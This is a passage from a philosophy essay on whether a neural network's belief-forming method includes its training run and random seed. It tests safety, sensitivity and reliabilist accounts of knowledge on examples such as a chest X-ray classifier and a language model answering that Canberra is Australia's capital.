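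A similar problem would arise for a language model if its method included its exact weights. The model could guess which training run had produced it, combine the guess with something it knew, and deduce the guess again. If the guess was right, the conclusion would be safe. So someone who defines a network's method by its weights can't accept all of Williamson's theory, though they could keep externalism about methods by rejecting his rule about deduction.

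Sound and shortcut networks differ internally, in their weights and the calculations they perform. If internal processing counts, internalists should also say that the two kinds of network use different methods. Internalism might seem to favour the procedure view, because internalists group together cases that the believer can't tell apart. But they would count the two methods as the same only if a method consists of how things appear to the believer, and if two networks that receive the same image count as having the same appearance. It is unclear what appearance would mean for a network.

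Haicheng Zhao argues that the search for a fixed rule for what counts as the same method is hopeless, because every rule he examines faces serious counterexamples. For example, grouping methods by experience explains why Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn if the fakes look just like it. But in Zhao's version of the case, the fakes look different and Henry still doesn't seem to know.

In another of his cases, Lucy sees a dachshund and believes that there is an animal in front of her. She could easily have been looking at a fake weasel instead, and her belief would then have been false. Yet once she recognises the dachshund, she seems to know that it is an animal. Counting looking at different kinds of object as different methods would make her belief safe, but it would also make Henry's belief safe, because real barns and fake barns are different kinds of object too.

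Zhao considers keeping the idea behind safety without a fixed rule, for instance by letting context determine which nearby errors are relevant. For the X-ray network, an engineer deciding whether to run the training again might count errors that arise with the other seeds, while a doctor discussing today's diagnosis might not. That would explain why both views are attractive, but safety would then give no single answer to which is correct.

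### Is another seed a nearby possibility?

Even if the method is the training procedure, the shortcut networks matter only if they exist in situations close enough to the actual one. Philosophers have explained closeness in terms of similarity, chance and normality.

Using seed 42 instead of 41 would have been a tiny change on the day of training. A year later, the two situations differ in the network's weights and perhaps in how it reads X-rays. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that two worlds can be close at one time and distant at another, and that safety depends on how similar they are when the believer forms the belief. This suggests that worlds where training used a different seed were close at the time of training but may no longer be close when the network reads an X-ray.

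A difference in the past isn't enough to make a world distant, though. Suppose Sally looks at red shoes under red lights. If the shop could easily have put out white shoes, she doesn't know that these are red, even though the shoes, like the seed, were chosen before the belief was formed. The cases still differ, because white shoes would have made Sally's belief false without changing how she judged, while a different seed may change how the network judges the patient but doesn't change the patient.

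In *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio examine whether chance can explain which possibilities are close. Physics allows a tiny chance that a dropped marble will pass through the floor. If every possibility with some chance of happening were close, nobody could know that a dropped marble would land on the floor. If only possibilities that still have a chance of happening were close, true beliefs about the past and present would nearly always be safe, because their truth is already settled.

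The second problem affects the seed directly. Before training, there was a 30% chance of a shortcut network. By the time the X-ray arrives, there is no chance that the company drew a different seed, so if we measure chance then, the other runs are irrelevant. But Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio think that a past draw can still matter. If someone believes, after a lottery draw but before anyone announces the result, that he has won, he could easily have been wrong even if he did win.

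They also describe a man who was likely, as of yesterday, to be drugged at noon today and hallucinate a tree. The person who would have drugged him died, and at noon he sees a real tree. Situations in which he hallucinates need no longer be close. The deployed network is more like this man than like the lottery winner, because it responds to its input as he responds to the tree, whereas the winner's belief had no connection to the draw that made it true.

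The share of bad runs also doesn't determine whether they are close. Williamson (2009) argues in *Probability and Danger* that safety isn't a matter of probability. If someone was shot, she wasn't safe from being shot, but it doesn't follow that her risk was large. On this conception, a procedure that yields one shortcut network in a thousand could still make an answer unsafe if that run counts as close, while one that yields thirty in a hundred might not if those runs are distant. Counting how often retrained networks fail therefore can't show by itself whether an answer is safe.

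The procedure view is most plausible if safety depends on what normally happens. Dutant (2010), in *Two Notions Of Safety*, distinguishes what could have happened in the specific circumstances from what could typically happen. Three in ten of the company's training runs yield a shortcut network, so that outcome is typical of its procedure. If we ask what typically happens when the company trains a network, it no longer matters that this network has already been trained.

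Dutant and Rosenkranz, in *Safety's Coordination Problems*, explain how normality differs from similarity. Similarity is symmetric, but one case can be more normal than another without the reverse being true. On a simple normality account, only cases at least as normal as the actual one can threaten a belief's safety. If the actual run used seed 41, an equally normal run with seed 42 can count, but a run in which a hardware fault scrambled the weights can't. This would give a defender of the procedure view a reason to include other seeds without including every possible accident. She would still have to show that the relevant standard is what is normal for the company's training rather than for the network it produced.

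### Closeness and knowledge

Williamson offers no independent test of closeness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that whether two cases are close enough depends partly on whether we are inclined to say that the believer knows. He doesn't intend safety as a procedure for working out who knows what. 3:16 AM reports that when Goldman looked for an independent test, Williamson replied that we may have to decide whether someone knows before we can decide whether her belief is safe.

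This makes counterexamples almost impossible. If Smith knows the time, the situations in which the clock has stopped aren't close enough to prevent her from knowing it. Bogardus therefore excludes Williamson's version and argues only against versions that define safety without mentioning knowledge. Williamson's approach can still be informative about the structure of knowledge. For example, it explains why nobody can know something false, since every case is close to itself.

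But safety can't settle the dispute about the X-ray network. Someone who thinks the network knows that the patient is ill will conclude that the other seeds aren't close, or that they lead to different methods, while someone who thinks it was too lucky to know will conclude that at least some of them are close. Neither can use safety to persuade the other, because each has already decided whether the network knows.

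## Does sensitivity favour the network or its training?

Much of the dispute about safety concerned which possible errors are close enough to count. Sensitivity is less open to that dispute because it depends only on what the believer would think, using the same method, in the nearest situation where the belief is false, however remote that situation is.

### Nozick's two conditions

Nozick proposed sensitivity as part of a theory on which knowledge is true belief that "tracks" the truth. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, abridged from his 1981 book, adds two conditions to the requirements that p is true and that S believes it:

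3. If p were false, S would not believe p.
4. If p were true, S would believe p.

Philosophers now call the third condition *sensitivity* and the fourth *adherence*. Nozick takes adherence to require that S would also believe p in nearby situations where p is true, so actually having a true belief isn't enough to satisfy it.

Nozick adds the adherence condition because of cases like this one. A man floats in a tank while psychologists stimulate his brain, and they happen to give him the belief that he is floating in a tank. If he weren't in the tank, he wouldn't believe that he was, so his belief is sensitive. But he doesn't know that he is in the tank, because his belief fails adherence. The psychologists could just as well have given him the opposite belief while he was floating there.

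Neither condition mentions a method yet. Nozick adds one because of an example that Bin Zhao (2025) discusses at length in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, her family would tell her he was well to spare her feelings, and she would believe them. Her belief therefore fails the third condition, although she surely knows that he is well. Holding her method fixed solves the problem, because if he were ill and she *saw* him, she would notice.

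Melchior (2021), in *Sensitivity and Inductive Knowledge Revisited*, gives the revised conditions in terms of possible worlds, where M is the method S actually used:

- **Sensitivity:** in the nearest worlds where p is false and S uses M to decide whether p, S does not believe p via M.
- **Adherence:** in the nearest worlds where p is true and S uses M to decide whether p, S believes p via M.

### The same from the inside

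Nozick also proposed a test for when two people, or one person on two occasions, use the same method. They do if their experiences are the same "from the inside". By this test, someone who sees a zebra and someone who hallucinates an identical one use the same method.

The test gives no clear result for a neural network. If networks have no experiences, either the test doesn't apply or all networks count as using the same method. If we count the input as the network's experience, any two networks that receive the same X-ray use the same method, even if one of them has random weights. If we count the activity inside the network, sound and shortcut networks use different methods, and two sound networks may also use different methods from each other. Nozick was writing about people and gives no reason to prefer any of these readings.

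Externalists about methods reject the test even for people. Haicheng Zhao (2023), in *Sensitivity, Safety, and Brains in Vats*, argues that this creates a problem. Suppose that scientists are secretly kidnapping students and turning them into brains in vats, wired up so that life seems to go on as usual. Suzy, a student in the same area, correctly believes that she isn't a brain in a vat. She doesn't seem to know it, since she could easily have been kidnapped. But if her method includes having working eyes, she could not use that method as a brain in a vat, so her belief is automatically sensitive.

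The network view has a similar problem. Suppose a company has two versions of a language model, A and B, and sends each user's question to one of them at random. Both answer "A" when asked which version is answering. A's answer is right, but A doesn't seem to know that it is. If A's method is its exact weights, though, that method could never give this answer falsely, because B has different weights. The procedure view avoids this problem if both versions came from the same training procedure, because it then counts B's false answer as a product of the same method.

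### A patient's X-ray

When the new hospital's sound, locked network correctly answers "ill", its input image shows a lung shadow. If the patient had been healthy, the image would have shown no shadow, and the network, with the same weights, would have answered "healthy". On the network view, its belief is therefore sensitive.

The procedure view can give the same verdict. It does not fix the seed, but worlds with other seeds count only if they are near enough to ours. The nearest world in which the patient is healthy differs from ours in the state of her lungs, and her lungs had no influence on last year's seed. So in that world the company still used seed 41.

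A defender of the procedure view might insist that worlds where training used other seeds are also near enough to count. The answer "ill" would still be sensitive, because the shortcut networks call everyone at the new hospital healthy. But the deployed network's correct answer "healthy" would not be sensitive, because thirty of the hundred networks would still have called that patient healthy if he had been ill.

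Simple safety allowed a shortcut network's correct answer about a very healthy patient, but sensitivity also excludes this case. In the nearest world where he is ill, there is still no scanner mark, so the network answers "healthy". A defender of the network view can therefore reject this lucky answer without considering any other patients.

She must not define the method too narrowly, though. Bin Zhao (2024) argues in *On Relativizing the Sensitivity Condition to Belief-Formation Methods* that very fine distinctions between methods make beliefs trivially insensitive. "Applying these weights to exactly this image" is that narrow. It always gives the same answer, so it would give that answer even if the answer were false. Sensitivity therefore prevents any of its answers from counting as knowledge, whereas simple safety let them count too easily.

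### A fact stored in the weights

Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia, and it correctly answers "Canberra". The input x is the question, which would have been the same if the capital had been Melbourne. If the weights w are also the same, so is the output f(w, x), which makes the belief insensitive on the network view. A model that samples its words might give a different answer, but not because the capital was different.

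*In Defense of Sensitivity* (Black and Murphy 2007) describes the idea behind the sensitivity condition as responsiveness, meaning that the method must be able to distinguish environments where p is true from relevant ones where p is false. A fixed network that receives only the question can't do this.

The answer "Canberra" is sensitive if the method includes training. If Melbourne had been the capital of Australia, encyclopedias and news reports would have said so, and training on them would have produced a network whose answer was "Melbourne".

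Human memory raises the same issue. Suppose a woman learned at school that Canberra is the capital of Australia and remembers it forty years later. If her method is only today's act of recall, with the contents of her memory held fixed, she would still have answered "Canberra" if the capital had been Melbourne. Few people would conclude from this that she doesn't know the capital. It is more natural to count her learning at school as part of her method, as Gerken's rule about memory also suggests.

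This comparison gives more reason to count training as part of the method for stored facts than for X-rays. At school, the woman acquired the belief she later recalled. Similarly, training on sentences about Canberra gave the model the content of its answer. The X-ray network's training taught it to read images but gave it no information about a patient who had not yet been X-rayed. One could therefore treat training as part of the method behind the model's answer about Canberra, but only as the way the X-ray network acquired its method.

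Even for stored facts, sensitivity requires only that the weights could have been different if the texts had been different, so we can keep the seed fixed. If Melbourne were the capital of Australia, training with seed 41 on that world's texts would presumably also produce a model that answers "Melbourne". The class view can give the same result if it treats the method as recalling what the texts said about capitals, since networks with different stored answers could share that method.

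### Where to put the method

The argument for including training also depends on how we word the sensitivity condition. Bin Zhao distinguishes two versions. The version above puts the method in the "if" part, so we look for the nearest world where p is false *and S uses M*. Other philosophers, including Tim Black, put the method in the "then" part. They look for the nearest world where p is false, whatever method S uses there, and ask whether S believes p by M.

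On this second version, the network view also makes "Canberra" sensitive. In the nearest world where Melbourne is the capital, the training texts are different, so the model has different weights. It therefore doesn't use the actual network's method to form the belief that Canberra is the capital.

Bin Zhao objects that the second version is too lenient. Suppose the grandmother's eyesight is so bad that she might mistake a sick person for a healthy one, and that her family would still lie to her if her grandson were ill. When she looks at him and believes he is well, she is right only by luck. Her belief still satisfies the second version, because if he were ill, she would believe he was well on her family's word and not by looking.

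There is a parallel case for networks. Suppose a company trains a model only on novels by a writer who would make Canberra the capital of Australia whatever the facts were. If Melbourne had been the capital, some other details in the novels would have been different, and so would the weights. The model would still have answered "Canberra", but on the network view it would have used a different method, because its weights would have been different. Its actual answer therefore counts as sensitive on the second version.

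On the network view, sensitivity doesn't distinguish this model from one trained on encyclopedias. Both models' answers are insensitive on the first version of the condition and sensitive on the second. If we count training as part of the method and use the first version, only the encyclopedia model's answer is sensitive. This is probably the best argument from sensitivity for including training, though we can also distinguish the two models on the class view.

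### Facts that might have changed

Suppose a model trained a year ago correctly says that Ruiz is the mayor of a certain town. If she weren't the mayor, it would most likely be because she had resigned in the past few months. The fixed network would still name her, and so would every other network trained on last year's texts. The answer is therefore insensitive whether the method is the trained network or the training procedure. A model that checks a search engine might do better, if the search is part of its method.

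Whether sensitivity favours the training procedure depends on what would most likely have been different if the belief were false. Melchior explains that on a *non-backtracking* reading of "if p were false", the past stays the same until the moment p becomes false. On this reading, the nearest world where Canberra isn't the capital is one where Australia has only just moved its capital. The training texts are then the same as in our world, so "Canberra" is insensitive on the procedure view too. The procedure view avoids this only on a *backtracking* reading, which lets the past differ as well, or if the question is about a particular date before training.

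But backtracking leads to uneven results. Suppose that Ruiz won her election by three votes, shortly before the model was trained. The nearest world in which she isn't mayor may be one where she lost, in which case the model's answer is sensitive on the procedure view. The mayor of the next town won easily but almost resigned last month, so the model's answer about him is insensitive. The model learned both facts from equally good news reports. Melchior similarly objects that sensitivity leads to different verdicts on people's inductive beliefs even when the believers are in equally good positions to know.

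Denying knowledge in these cases may also be too strict. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down a well-maintained chute that has never failed, and believes that the bag is now in the basement. He seems to know this. But he would have believed the same thing if the bag had got stuck, so his belief fails the first version of the condition. Likewise, most people would say that the woman who learned about Canberra at school knows that it is *still* the capital, although she wouldn't have heard about a change this morning.

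Some defenders of sensitivity reply that Ernie knows only that the bag is *very probably* in the basement. Bin Zhao finds this implausible, since we ordinarily say we know that the sun will rise tomorrow, not just that it probably will. The reply is easier to accept for a model's year-old information about a mayor.

### Adherence and the other seeds

The ill patient at the new hospital has a clear lung shadow. If the technician had taken her X-ray from a slightly different angle, the deployed network would still have answered "ill", so its answer meets the adherence condition on the network view. Thirty of the hundred training runs would have missed her illness, so on the procedure view the answer fails the condition if those runs count as nearby.

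Adherence therefore captures the objection behind the procedure view more directly than safety does. A network that answers "healthy" for the patient fails to believe something true. Adherence rules out this failure, which simple safety does not count.

The same happens with obscure facts. Nearly every training run on a large text collection would presumably learn that Canberra is Australia's capital, but runs may differ about rarer facts, since van der Wal and colleagues' models often disagreed on individual questions. Suppose that 70 of 100 runs learn which village a minor poet was born in. Counting training as part of the method makes a correct answer sensitive, but leaving the random seed open makes it fail adherence, because the other 30 runs don't learn the village.

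The table gives the results for correct answers, using the first version of the sensitivity condition and a backtracking reading. For the procedure view, the results also depend on the assumption that the other seeds are nearby.

| Correct answer | Network view | Procedure view |
|---|---|---|
| "Ill" at the new hospital | Sensitive, adherent | Sensitive, not adherent |
| "Healthy" at the new hospital | Sensitive, adherent | Not sensitive, adherent |
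| Capital of Australia | Not sensitive, adherent | Sensitive, adherent |
| Poet's birthplace | Not sensitive, adherent | Sensitive, not adherent |
| Mayor who might have resigned since training | Not sensitive, adherent | Not sensitive, adherent if nearly all runs learn it |

A method that includes training but fixes the seed does better than either view. It makes the first four answers both sensitive and adherent, because the data can vary with the facts while the seed stays the same. A reason to treat the data and the seed differently, independent of these verdicts, is that the texts carry information about Australia's capital and the seed doesn't. But this method doesn't support the procedure view, which requires that the seed be allowed to vary.

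A defender of the procedure view could drop adherence because it depends on Nozick's special reading of the conditional "if p were true, S would believe p". As Melchior notes, standard theories make this conditional trivially true whenever S truly believes p. But without adherence, the defender loses her objection to the deployed network's answer "ill".

### Can any account of methods work?

Alfano (2009) argues in *Sensitivity theory and the individuation of belief-formation methods* that Nozick's two conditions conflict even when applied to people, because sensitivity needs a fine-grained division of methods and adherence needs a coarse-grained one. Alfano concludes that Nozick's followers must either find a workable rule for dividing methods or stop claiming that their conditions are sufficient for knowledge.

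The networks show a similar conflict, but sometimes in the opposite direction. For the poet's birthplace, sensitivity requires the broader method, which includes networks with other weights, while adherence requires a narrower one that excludes the seeds that would have missed the fact. Fixing the seed resolves the conflict here, but it doesn't answer Alfano's argument about people, whose methods have no obvious counterpart to a seed.

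Bin Zhao concludes more broadly that coarse divisions between methods still face counterexamples, that fine ones make beliefs trivially insensitive, and that no fixed place for the method in the sensitivity condition handles every case. Putting the method in the "if" part wrongly implies that Ernie doesn't know where his rubbish is, while putting it in the "then" part lets the grandmother with bad eyesight meet the condition when she shouldn't.

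Kelly Becker has defended sensitivity in two ways. *Methods and how to individuate them* (2012) keeps methods, ties sensitivity to the one the believer actually used, and tries to resolve the alleged tension in Nozick's account. *Dretskean Sensitivity and Higher-Level Knowledge* (2025) cites the complaints by Alfano and both Zhaos and proposes testing the believer's *reasons* instead, an idea from Fred Dretske. If S believes p on the basis of a reason R, the test is whether R would still have been the case if p had been false, regardless of what S would have believed then or by what method. The grandmother's reason is that her grandson looks healthy. If he were ill, he wouldn't look healthy, so what her family would have told her is irrelevant.

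This proposal also makes other seeds irrelevant for the X-ray networks. The deployed network's reason for its output "ill" is the lung shadow, which wouldn't have been there if the patient had been healthy. A shortcut network's reason for its output "healthy" is the absence of a scanner mark, and the mark would have been absent even if the patient had been ill. Becker sets adherence aside, so the thirty runs that would have missed the ill patient don't count against the deployed network's output on that ground either.

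For stored facts, the natural candidate for the reason is that the training texts named Canberra as the capital. This reason is sensitive, because the texts wouldn't have named Canberra if Melbourne had been the capital. Dretske allows that a person may have forgotten her reason, but he requires that she either know that it holds or have it as an experience. The woman who has forgotten how she learned about Canberra did once have such an experience, when she heard or read it. A language model may not know what its training texts said. If it doesn't, it meets the requirement only if processing those texts during training counts as an experience.

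## Does the answer depend on whose belief is judged?

A doctor at the new hospital who reads the network's output "ill" comes to believe that her patient is ill. The developer, who trained the network once and deployed the result, believes that it will usually be right at hospitals like this one. These two people have beliefs even if the network has none. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes a view on which a well-trained stop-sign detector gives us evidence of stop signs, and we can reasonably form beliefs from its outputs without treating these outputs as being about stop signs. A reliabilist who accepts this view has no network belief to judge, but she still has to say how the doctor and the developer formed their beliefs.

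### The developer and the seed

The developer's method plausibly includes drawing a seed. She ran the training procedure, tested the network on held-out images and concluded that it was sound. All 100 seeds produce networks that score 95% on her test, so she would have reached the same conclusion with any of them. She would have been wrong with 30 of them, so this method is right only 70% of the time.

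The developer's belief that the network she deployed is sound also fails the other two conditions, safety and sensitivity. It is unsafe because changing the seed can make it false, although this can't make the network's answer "ill" false. It is insensitive because she would still have believed it if training had produced a shortcut network.

She could reply that her belief is about one particular set of weights, and that another seed would have given her a belief about a different network. Her belief might then satisfy simple safety, but her method would still often lead to false beliefs of the same kind.

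This doesn't show that the network's own answers are faulty, since the network didn't draw the seed. Similarly, an optician who picks good lenses from a partly faulty batch may not know that they are good, but the customer who wears them still sees clearly.

### This device or this product

The doctor didn't draw the seed either. Her method might be "trusting this device", with its present weights, or "trusting this product", with whatever weights the company has installed. Suppose the product has had five versions, each used for the same length of time, and one was a shortcut network. At the new hospital, trusting the present device is 95% reliable, but trusting the product is only (4 × 95 + 50) / 5 = 86% reliable. Trusting the product covers all the networks the company has installed, but not the others that different seeds would have produced.

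In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) choose something close to the device. They treat a clinician working with an AI system as a process that can be repeated with different patients and even different clinicians, while the task, the AI and the rules for consulting it stay fixed. They also warn that researchers know little about whether a team that outperforms both its members will still do so after an update.

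The case for judging the doctor's belief by the product is that nothing in her changes when the company updates the software overnight. She reads the same screen and believes the answer it shows. If Goldman's restriction to events inside the nervous system applies to her, her process is believing the screen, and the network isn't part of it. That process's reliability depends on which networks supply the answers where she works.

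A doctor may also do more than repeat the network's output. Suppose she looks at each X-ray herself, catches four in five of the ill patients whom a shortcut network would call healthy, and never overrules a correct answer. With a shortcut network, her accuracy at the new hospital would be 90% instead of 50%. If she corrects none of a sound network's mistakes, her average accuracy over all 100 seeds would be 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 93.5%. If justification requires 90% accuracy, her belief meets that threshold even when we average over every seed, but the network's own answer doesn't.

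### Reliable here but not everywhere

Stefan Buijsman's argument for judging reliability over a local range is about someone who relies completely on the system. She can't see the image, knows little except that the system did well in tests, and believes the image contains a dog because that is the system's output. A good system might be right about more than 90% of its test images. But almost every such system is unreliable over all possible images, since most combinations of pixels are meaningless and the system usually has no way to answer "none of these".

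A classifier can be unreliable even when the range is restricted to realistic images. In an experiment that Buijsman cites, one recognised vehicles in ordinary positions but misclassified 97% of the possible poses, mistaking an overturned school bus for a snowplough, for example. A system can also become unreliable when the world changes, as programs that forecast demand for goods did at the start of the Covid pandemic. Yet Buijsman thinks people can clearly gain justified beliefs from such systems by using them on suitable inputs. If so, justification can't require reliability over all possible inputs.

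Buijsman argues that the leading solutions to the generality problem don't support a narrower description of the method, such as "believing this system about vehicles in ordinary positions". On Comesaña's rule, the user's evidence is that the system reports a dog, whatever the image looks like. Olsson and Jönsson appeal to how people naturally describe the process, and people would probably say that the user believes it "because the AI says so". On Lyons's rule, an odd input changes neither the system's algorithm nor the way the user thinks. Beebe's statistical rule would divide the process further, but it would keep dividing until it had separated the true beliefs from the false ones.

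When applied to the network's own belief, Comesaña's rule separated sound networks from shortcut networks, because the two kinds respond to different features of the X-ray. The doctor's evidence is only what the screen shows, so the same rule groups her with a doctor who trusts a shortcut network. Lyons's rule also groups the two doctors together if her process includes only her own thinking. If it includes the network's steps, as Buijsman assumes, Lyons's rule separates them.

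Buijsman therefore leaves the type broad and restricts the cases over which we measure its reliability, in two ways:

- **Content.** The range includes cases where the system gives a similar answer and cases where it should have done. Image classifiers recognise teapots and hammers well but screens and printers badly, so a figure for all objects would say little about a belief that there is a hammer.
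- **Input.** The range includes only inputs that differ from the actual one in small and plausible ways. One system for classifying gender from photographs was about 99% accurate for white men but only 65.3% accurate for the group it served worst. A belief about a white man's photograph could be justified even though a belief about someone in that group was not.

The system's reliability over this range must not be accidental, though Buijsman leaves explaining what counts as accidental to later work. The range must also be reasonably large, and we must choose it without looking at where the system succeeds. Otherwise, someone who "multiplies" by adding could count as reliable over a range containing only 2 × 2.

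This proposal gives the expected verdict on the doctor's belief that her patient is ill, since the sound network does well on similar X-rays from the new hospital. Its verdict is less clear when a shortcut network correctly classifies a patient with very clear lungs as healthy. If the range contains only X-rays with equally clear lungs, the network is right about nearly all of them. To exclude the network's answer, Buijsman needs a range wide enough to include some ill patients, or an account of accidental reliability that covers the case.

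### Similar training runs

Buijsman varies the input and keeps the system fixed. A defender of the procedure view could apply the same idea to training runs, counting only those similar to the run that produced the deployed network. This would avoid counting every failure of the procedure against the network, but it requires a measure of similarity between runs.

Training runs aren't alike just because their seeds are neighbouring numbers, such as 41 and 42. Comparing the final weights is no better, since two networks can have the same units in a different order, and so different weights, yet give identical answers. Comparing which features the networks respond to works better, but then the relevant runs are those that produced sound networks, which leads to the class view.

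She could instead compare the runs step by step and count only those that differ slightly from the actual one, for instance because two images swapped places in the training order. This keeps training as part of the method without adopting the class view. If such changes almost never turn a sound network into a shortcut network, the deployed network's answers would pass. If they often do, its soundness was fragile, and the procedure view's complaint would be stronger than if it rested only on the thirty other seeds that went wrong. Experiments that draw a completely new seed don't measure how often these small changes produce a shortcut network.

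### How the developers built the algorithm

Juan Durán's computational reliabilism gives more weight to how an algorithm was made. According to *Beyond transparency*, developers must have specified, coded and maintained a reliable algorithm with the help of *reliability indicators*. Some of these are technical, such as careful data collection and testing. Others concern expert knowledge and the algorithm's connection to established science, or how a scientific community debates and replicates its results.

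Durán's main example is a network that two researchers trained on about 1,850 ID photographs to label faces "criminal" or "non-criminal". Its AUC was 0.954, but Durán denies that its output justifies believing that someone is a criminal, because its categories have no basis in research on crime. Unreliability alone would explain this verdict if the network would often be wrong about new people, even though the example seems to show that an algorithm's construction matters in addition to its accuracy. The AUC doesn't rule out such errors, since it measures only how well the network separated photographs with two labels, and the poor construction is a reason to expect them.

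Durán's wording allows both readings. The words "indicator" and "marker" suggest that good construction is evidence of reliability, but Durán also writes that indicators have a "reliability-conferring property". The comparison with a microscope suggests a third possibility. Makers use the laws of optics to build and calibrate a microscope, and this *causes* it to be reliable, but using the microscope doesn't include building it.

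Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2018) fits this third possibility better than the idea that training is part of the method. It identifies the reliable process with the computer simulation itself, and treats testing and expert knowledge as sources for attributing reliability to it. Another source is *robustness analysis*, in which researchers build several different models of the same thing and check whether they agree, to find out whether a result is an artefact of one model. Retraining a network with new seeds is a limited version of this, because the models in a proper robustness analysis differ in structure and not just in their starting conditions. On this account, the other networks help us judge the deployed one without being part of its method.

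The readings differ about a network whose randomly drawn weights happen to match those of the network from seed 41. If good construction is only evidence or a cause of reliability, a doctor who trusts the random network uses a method just as reliable as her colleague's, though she has less reason to think so. If justification requires good construction, her belief is unjustified. Even then, the result is closer to the acquisition view than to the procedure view, because the requirement concerns how the company made this network. Replication is one of Durán's indicators, so retraining could count, but Durán doesn't treat any single indicator as decisive.

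*Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?* (Thalmann 2026) concludes that an approach like Durán's changes who the knower is. On this approach, knowledge belongs to the wider group of people and institutions that train, test and correct the network, not to the network alone. If so, this group is a fourth believer, and it did the training itself. Its method would naturally include the seed, any later tests and the choice among runs, so it could be much more reliable than a single unchecked run.

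### Letting the evaluator choose

Mark Heller argued in 1995 that reliabilists don't need a general rule for choosing the type, because the context of the person making the judgement selects it. *Reliabilism and Relativism* (2015) reports his example of a reliable car. This morning's start belongs to many types, such as starting in the morning and starting in normal conditions, but we call the car reliable without first working out which type we mean. Heller also points out that a phrase like "the process that produced her belief" refers to different things in different contexts. The 2015 paper illustrates this with "the cat is on the mat", where "the cat" refers to different cats in different conversations.

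Conee and Feldman accept that context affects how reliable something must be to count as "reliable", and that it sometimes selects a type of process. If Jones says that he starts his old car by rolling it downhill, by jump-starting it or by praying and turning the key, and then calls today's process reliable, we know which of the three he means. But when he says that Smith knows there is a maple tree nearby, he probably isn't thinking about any type of process, and what he says is still true.

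Evaluators can also be wrong about which process produced a belief. Jones sees Smith glimpse a bird in poor light and name its species. He assumes she identified it by sight and concludes that she doesn't know what it is, but she recognised its song. Whether she knows depends on the process she used, not the one Jones imagines.

*Reliabilism and Relativism* tries to meet this objection by letting the evaluator's purposes, rather than the conversation, determine the relevant type. Suppose an impatient driver crashes at a congested roundabout. A jury deciding who was responsible needs an explanation that mentions his impatience, while a city planner who wants fewer crashes needs one that mentions the traffic. Either could be wrong about which explanation best serves their purpose. Similarly, the relevant type is whichever type of the actual process best explains the belief for the evaluator's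 purposes, even if she hasn't thought of it. A belief can therefore be justified relative to one purpose and unjustified relative to another.

Ball (2015) also defends a contextual solution, arguing that some situations demand more reliability than others. This argument supports only the part of the solution that Conee and Feldman already accept. If one hospital requires 80% reliability and another requires 90%, they may disagree about whether a process that is right 81.5% of the time is reliable enough, but their standards don't determine whether that process includes the other seeds.

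### One diagnosis or a training recipe

If our purpose determines which type of method we judge, a doctor deciding whether to treat today's patient holds the weights fixed, because the most useful explanation for her is that this network detected a lung shadow. An engineer deciding whether to reuse the training recipe also considers networks trained from other random seeds, as she might when judging safety.

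But this difference may not require contextualism, because the engineer is judging a training recipe while the doctor is judging a belief. They can agree that 30% of runs fail and that today's diagnosis came from a run that didn't. They disagree only if the engineer adds that the diagnosis is unjustified *because* other runs fail, which her job doesn't require her to say.

A philosopher may ask whether the network itself knows that the patient is ill, without having a treatment or a training recipe to choose. Requiring that the process really belong to the chosen type doesn't help her, because the diagnosis came from both this network and the company's training procedure. If only practical purposes select the type, her question may have no single answer. A contextualist can accept this and say that the diagnosis is justified relative to the doctor's purpose and perhaps not relative to another.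 Someone who thinks that whether the network knows doesn't depend on who is asking still needs a rule for identifying its method that doesn't mention the evaluator.
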